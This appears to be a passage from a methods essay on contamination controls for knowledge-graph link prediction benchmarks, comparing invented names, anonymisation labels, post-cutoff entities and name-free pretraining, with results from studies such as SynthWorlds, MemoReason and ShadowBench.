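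The new benchmark is harder in at least two ways. Its descriptions appear to be Wikidata's short labels, such as "Hotel in Potsdam", instead of the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Some of its answers also postdate Wikidata5M, which appeared in 2019, and the answer in one published example has a number instead of a name. These differences may explain why SimKGC's MRR was 0.169 here, compared with 0.403 on Wikidata5M-SI.

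They do not explain a score of zero. Many of the new facts have ordinary answers, such as the United States as a programme's country of origin, so a model that always gave the most common answer for each relation would get some of the 3,664 queries right. A score of zero even on Hits@10 suggests a fault in the set-up. The model might have received its input in an unfamiliar format, or the evaluator might have failed to match its output to the benchmark's entities. Until someone re-runs the experiment, the result is weak evidence that text-based models fail on new entities.

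### The same facts under invented names

A benchmark designer can rename familiar entities instead of looking for new ones. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two versions of the same world that differ only in entity names.

1. Sample a connected set of triples from Wikidata.
2. Give every named entity an invented name of the same type, and change the dates. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.
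3. Have a language model write an encyclopaedia-style page about each entity from the renamed triples.
4. Copy the pages and put the real names back.

The result is two sets of more than 6,000 pages, each covering 161,000 facts. Any difference between a model's scores on the two sets should come from what it knows about the real entities. Gu and colleagues call this difference the knowledge advantage gap:

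gap = score with real names − score with invented names.

Six models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Kimi K2, answered 1,200 questions that each combine two to four facts. Without pages to consult, they had an F1 score of about 20 out of 100 on the version with real names and almost zero on the version with invented names. The invented names therefore kept the models from answering from memory.

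When the researchers supplied all the necessary pages, mixed with irrelevant ones, the gap disappeared, and some models did slightly better with invented names. This is the clearest evidence that the models could combine facts about unfamiliar entities just as well as facts about familiar ones.

Between these extremes, the models had to find the pages themselves, and a gap remained. A single round of retrieval raised scores on both versions but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini. Letting the models alternate between reasoning and retrieving made the gap smaller than it was without any pages, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini. The search system, which used a language model to index the pages, found fewer of the right pages in the invented world, so part of the gap may come from the search system rather than the model answering the questions.

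In a second task, the models had to get from one page to another by clicking links. When they could see only the links, they succeeded 20 to 30 percentage points more often in the real world. This was because they used knowledge from outside the pages, as their written reasoning shows. One model, on its way to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area, reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had opened mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini brought in at least one outside entity in 48% of its steps, and Gemini in 60%. When the models could read the full pages, these shares fell to 35% and 15%, and the gap in success rates narrowed by 9.3 and 7.0 points.

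In link prediction, a model can therefore use memory even when it does not recall the answer. Suppose the toy graph were real and a model searched it for Dag's citizenship. If the model had memorised that Film2 was shot in Chile, it could use that fact to decide where to search and then find the supporting triples. An evaluator who checked only whether the model cited a valid path would not detect that memory had helped.

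### Replacing part of a document

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, applied the same idea to documents that contain everything needed to answer a question. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing names, numbers and dates. Rules kept each version coherent, such as requiring the new numbers of injured and dead to add up to the new number of casualties. A language model drafted the annotations, and human checkers changed almost half of the questions and answers. The whole process took about 200 hours.

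The instructions told the models to use only the document, but all nine still scored lower on the fictitious versions. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Real documents | Fictitious documents | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 |
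| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 |

When a model's score is already high, a drop of a few points can mean a large relative increase in errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 1.8 times as many errors on the fictitious documents as on the real ones. The overall figures also include questions whose answers do not change with the names and questions that the document cannot answer. On reasoning questions whose answers did change, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points.

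Familiarity helped the models in some way other than letting them skip the reasoning and recall the real answer. Tighidet and colleagues checked how often a wrong answer about a fictitious document was the right answer for the original. On reasoning questions, this happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of errors, and it remained rare when they kept the famous names and changed only the numbers and dates. The study does not identify how familiarity helped. One possibility is that models track invented names less reliably through a text because the names are unusual strings of characters, in which case some of the gap would not be due to memory.

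The researchers also tested replacing only some of the entities, from 10% upwards. For six of the seven models with complete results, accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of the entities had changed, and it rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points when all of them had. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 91.9% at 80% replacement and 92.3% at 100%. In a half-changed document, a real company may have an invented founder, so the text contradicts what the model has learned. The rise is too small to be certain for any one model, but it counts against designing benchmarks that rename only the unseen entity and leave its neighbours unchanged.

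Renaming only Dag has a second problem, because a model that knew the cast of Film2 could work out who he was. If we renamed Dag, Film2 and Chile consistently, a model could still use the rule about actors and film countries to find the country's new name, but it couldn't find that name from memorised facts.

### Lost memory and lost clues

The BRINK results suggested that a real name helps a model both recall memorised facts about an entity and infer the entity's type. Replacing names with numbers removes both kinds of help, so the drop in score overstates how much memorisation contributed.

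To separate the effect of memory from that of clues in the names, a designer needs three versions of the same questions. Suppose a model scores 60% with real names, 50% with plausible invented names and 35% with random numbers. Memory then accounts for about 10 points and the clues in the names for about 15. With only the first and last versions, the designer might attribute the whole 25-point drop to memory. BRINK's naming experiment had no version with invented names, and neither SynthWorlds nor MemoReason has one with numbers, so none of them measures both effects.

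Even the three-way comparison is approximate, because inventing names also removes some clues. A new name for Sam Witwer may not sound American, and a new title for the film *Yambaó* may not suggest Latin America.

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) shows how much replacing names with generic labels can hurt a model's performance. The study, which was motivated by privacy, ran five models on eleven general benchmarks, once with the original text and once with labels in place of names, so that London might become "LOC-1". In one school science question about what a solar eclipse is, the labels replaced the Earth and the Sun, and the model chose the wrong answer. It still knew what an eclipse was, but the question had become unanswerable because the labels didn't show which body was which.

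The effect varied widely between benchmarks. GPT-4o mini kept its score of 0.70 on MUSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, but fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on RGB, which asks questions about retrieved documents. In SynthWorlds, invented names did not lower scores when the models had the right pages. The models and questions differ, but the contrast suggests that labels can lower scores in ways that plausible names do not. The anonymising software also made mistakes, and an inconsistent label would break the link between a question and its document. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, four of the five models improved, perhaps because the names had been triggering false associations.

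The type of label matters too. On MUSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when each entity had its own label, 0.58 when every city became "CITY", and 0.52 when the same blank replaced every name. In a graph, shared labels would merge different entities. If Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dag all became "PERSON", the toy graph would show one person with two citizenships, and nobody could recover the rule about film countries.

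### Pretraining without names

A designer can also keep the test unchanged and train the model from scratch, as with KGT5. This rules out contamination from the wider web, but the descriptions of other entities can still mention a hidden entity. The model also lacks the general language skills that pretraining provides.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to train models that have language skills but lack factual knowledge. Before pretraining, they replaced the named entities in each document with labels such as "PERSON184". Each name keeps one label within a document, but the labels are not consistent across documents, so the model cannot accumulate facts about any entity. They trained pairs of models with the same architecture on the same text, one with names and one without. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on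 2.5 to 20 billion tokens, far less text than a leading commercial model is trained on. The table gives accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter pair.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts), no text supplied | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| LAMA, relevant text supplied | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| SQuAD (reading questions), no text supplied | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, relevant text supplied | 50.5% | 53.9% |

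The model trained without names could answer almost nothing from memory, but it did slightly better than the ordinary model when given the relevant text. Supplying the text raised the ordinary model's score on LAMA by only 6.5 points, so most of that score did not depend on the text. A benchmark designer would want a control model to behave like the one trained without names, since nearly all of that model's score comes from the supplied text.

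However, the near-zero recall is partly due to the procedure. The researchers describe anonymising the questions as well as the training text, so a question about a famous person's birthplace would ask where "PERSON1" was born. No model could answer that from memory. The result shows that the model has no usable memory when the test hides the names. A better test of what it learned would identify people by description.

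Some facts still get through, partly because the software missed 10% to 13% of the names in a sample of 50 documents. The researchers also kept numbers, dates and pronouns, because removing them would make the text harder to understand, so a phrase like "the 44th President" still identifies one person. The software usually gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different labels, which is a problem for graphs because it splits one entity into two. Cohen and colleagues tested question answering, fact-checking and common sense but not link prediction, so their results don't show how such a model would do on a benchmark like Wikidata5M-SI.

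### Recognising someone from a description

All the controls that hide names assume that a model cannot work out which entity a label stands for. Maharjan and Liu (2026) tested this assumption in *ShadowBench*. Each of its 7,074 multiple-choice questions describes a person, company or product by one fact, calls it "the subject", and asks which other fact is true of it. The 481 entities come from technology, tennis and film acting. Half of the material covers the most popular tenth of entities in each field and half covers the least popular tenth, with popularity measured by page views, references and article length. Maharjan and Liu then asked the same questions with the names put back.

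| Model | Well-known actors, named | Well-known actors, unnamed | Little-known actors, named | Little-known actors, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 95.4% | 77.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 78.4% | 61.7% |

Maharjan and Liu emphasise how far scores fall when names are hidden, by up to 20.6 points for GPT-5.4 on little-known actors, and conclude that a model's knowledge is tied to names. The results on well-known actors are more worrying for a designer of anonymised tests. The two strongest models lost at most 1.5 points on these actors, so they could still connect a famous person's facts without the name.

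The models' written reasoning shows that they often do this by recovering the name. Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and asked them again, telling it not to mention the subject's name while reasoning. Its accuracy dropped from 100% to 63%. Part of the drop may come from the selection, since some of the original answers were probably lucky guesses that the model would miss on a second attempt. Still, the result fits the idea that the model first identifies the subject and then looks up the rest by name.

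Small clues can also reveal an answer without identifying anyone. In the first version of the benchmark, the researchers removed the names but left the pronouns, and models used "she" to rule out the men. Models then used dates to rule out people from the wrong era, and phrases such as "Best Actress" to rule out one sex. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on well-known actors fell from 57% to 48% and then 44% across the three versions as the researchers removed these clues.

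A model could still recognise Sam Witwer with his name masked, because his description would list his parts in *Battlestar Galactica* and *Being Human*, a combination few other actors share. His context facts would identify him just as easily. Masking works better for the long-tail entities that Wikidata5M-SI uses, but the strongest models still correctly answered 57% to 81% of ShadowBench's questions about unnamed little-known entities. To stop a model from recognising an entity, a designer has to change its neighbours and dates as well as its name.

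### What each control removes

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Entities newer than the model | Most memorised facts about the entity | Knowledge of its neighbours, clues in its name, text published before its inception |
| Labels or numbers for names | The direct route from a name to memorised facts, and most clues in names | Descriptions, dates and neighbours that identify the entity |
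| Invented names throughout | The route from any name to memorised facts | Clues to each entity's type, general knowledge, the shape of the graph |
| Training from scratch | Everything outside the training data | Mentions of the hidden entity in other entities' text |
| Pretraining on anonymised text | Most facts about named entities | Missed names, dates, pronouns, identifying descriptions |

Consistent invented names fit link prediction best, because they preserve every path in the graph and work with any model. There is also good evidence that they prevent recognition, since in SynthWorlds the models' reasoning never brought in outside entities when the names were invented. However, renaming requires checking each name's type and the names derived from it, and SynthWorlds' automatic method works only if the source graph is accurate. Invented names also exclude knowledge that a model would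 legitimately use in practice, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would fill gaps in Wikidata itself.

Using entities that appeared after the model's training cutoff keeps the test realistic, but the test goes out of date. A designer could combine this control with invented names by supplying a fixed set of context facts, allowing no web search, and running the queries with both real and invented names. Any remaining gap would then come mostly from the neighbours and from clues in the names.

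A designer who can't rename the entities can still ask the model every test question without the graph, as Gu and colleagues did. The designer then needs to compare the result with a popularity baseline, because a model can guess that a new actor is American without any information about that person. If the model does much better than the baseline, it already has some of the answers, and those answers will count towards its score with the graph.
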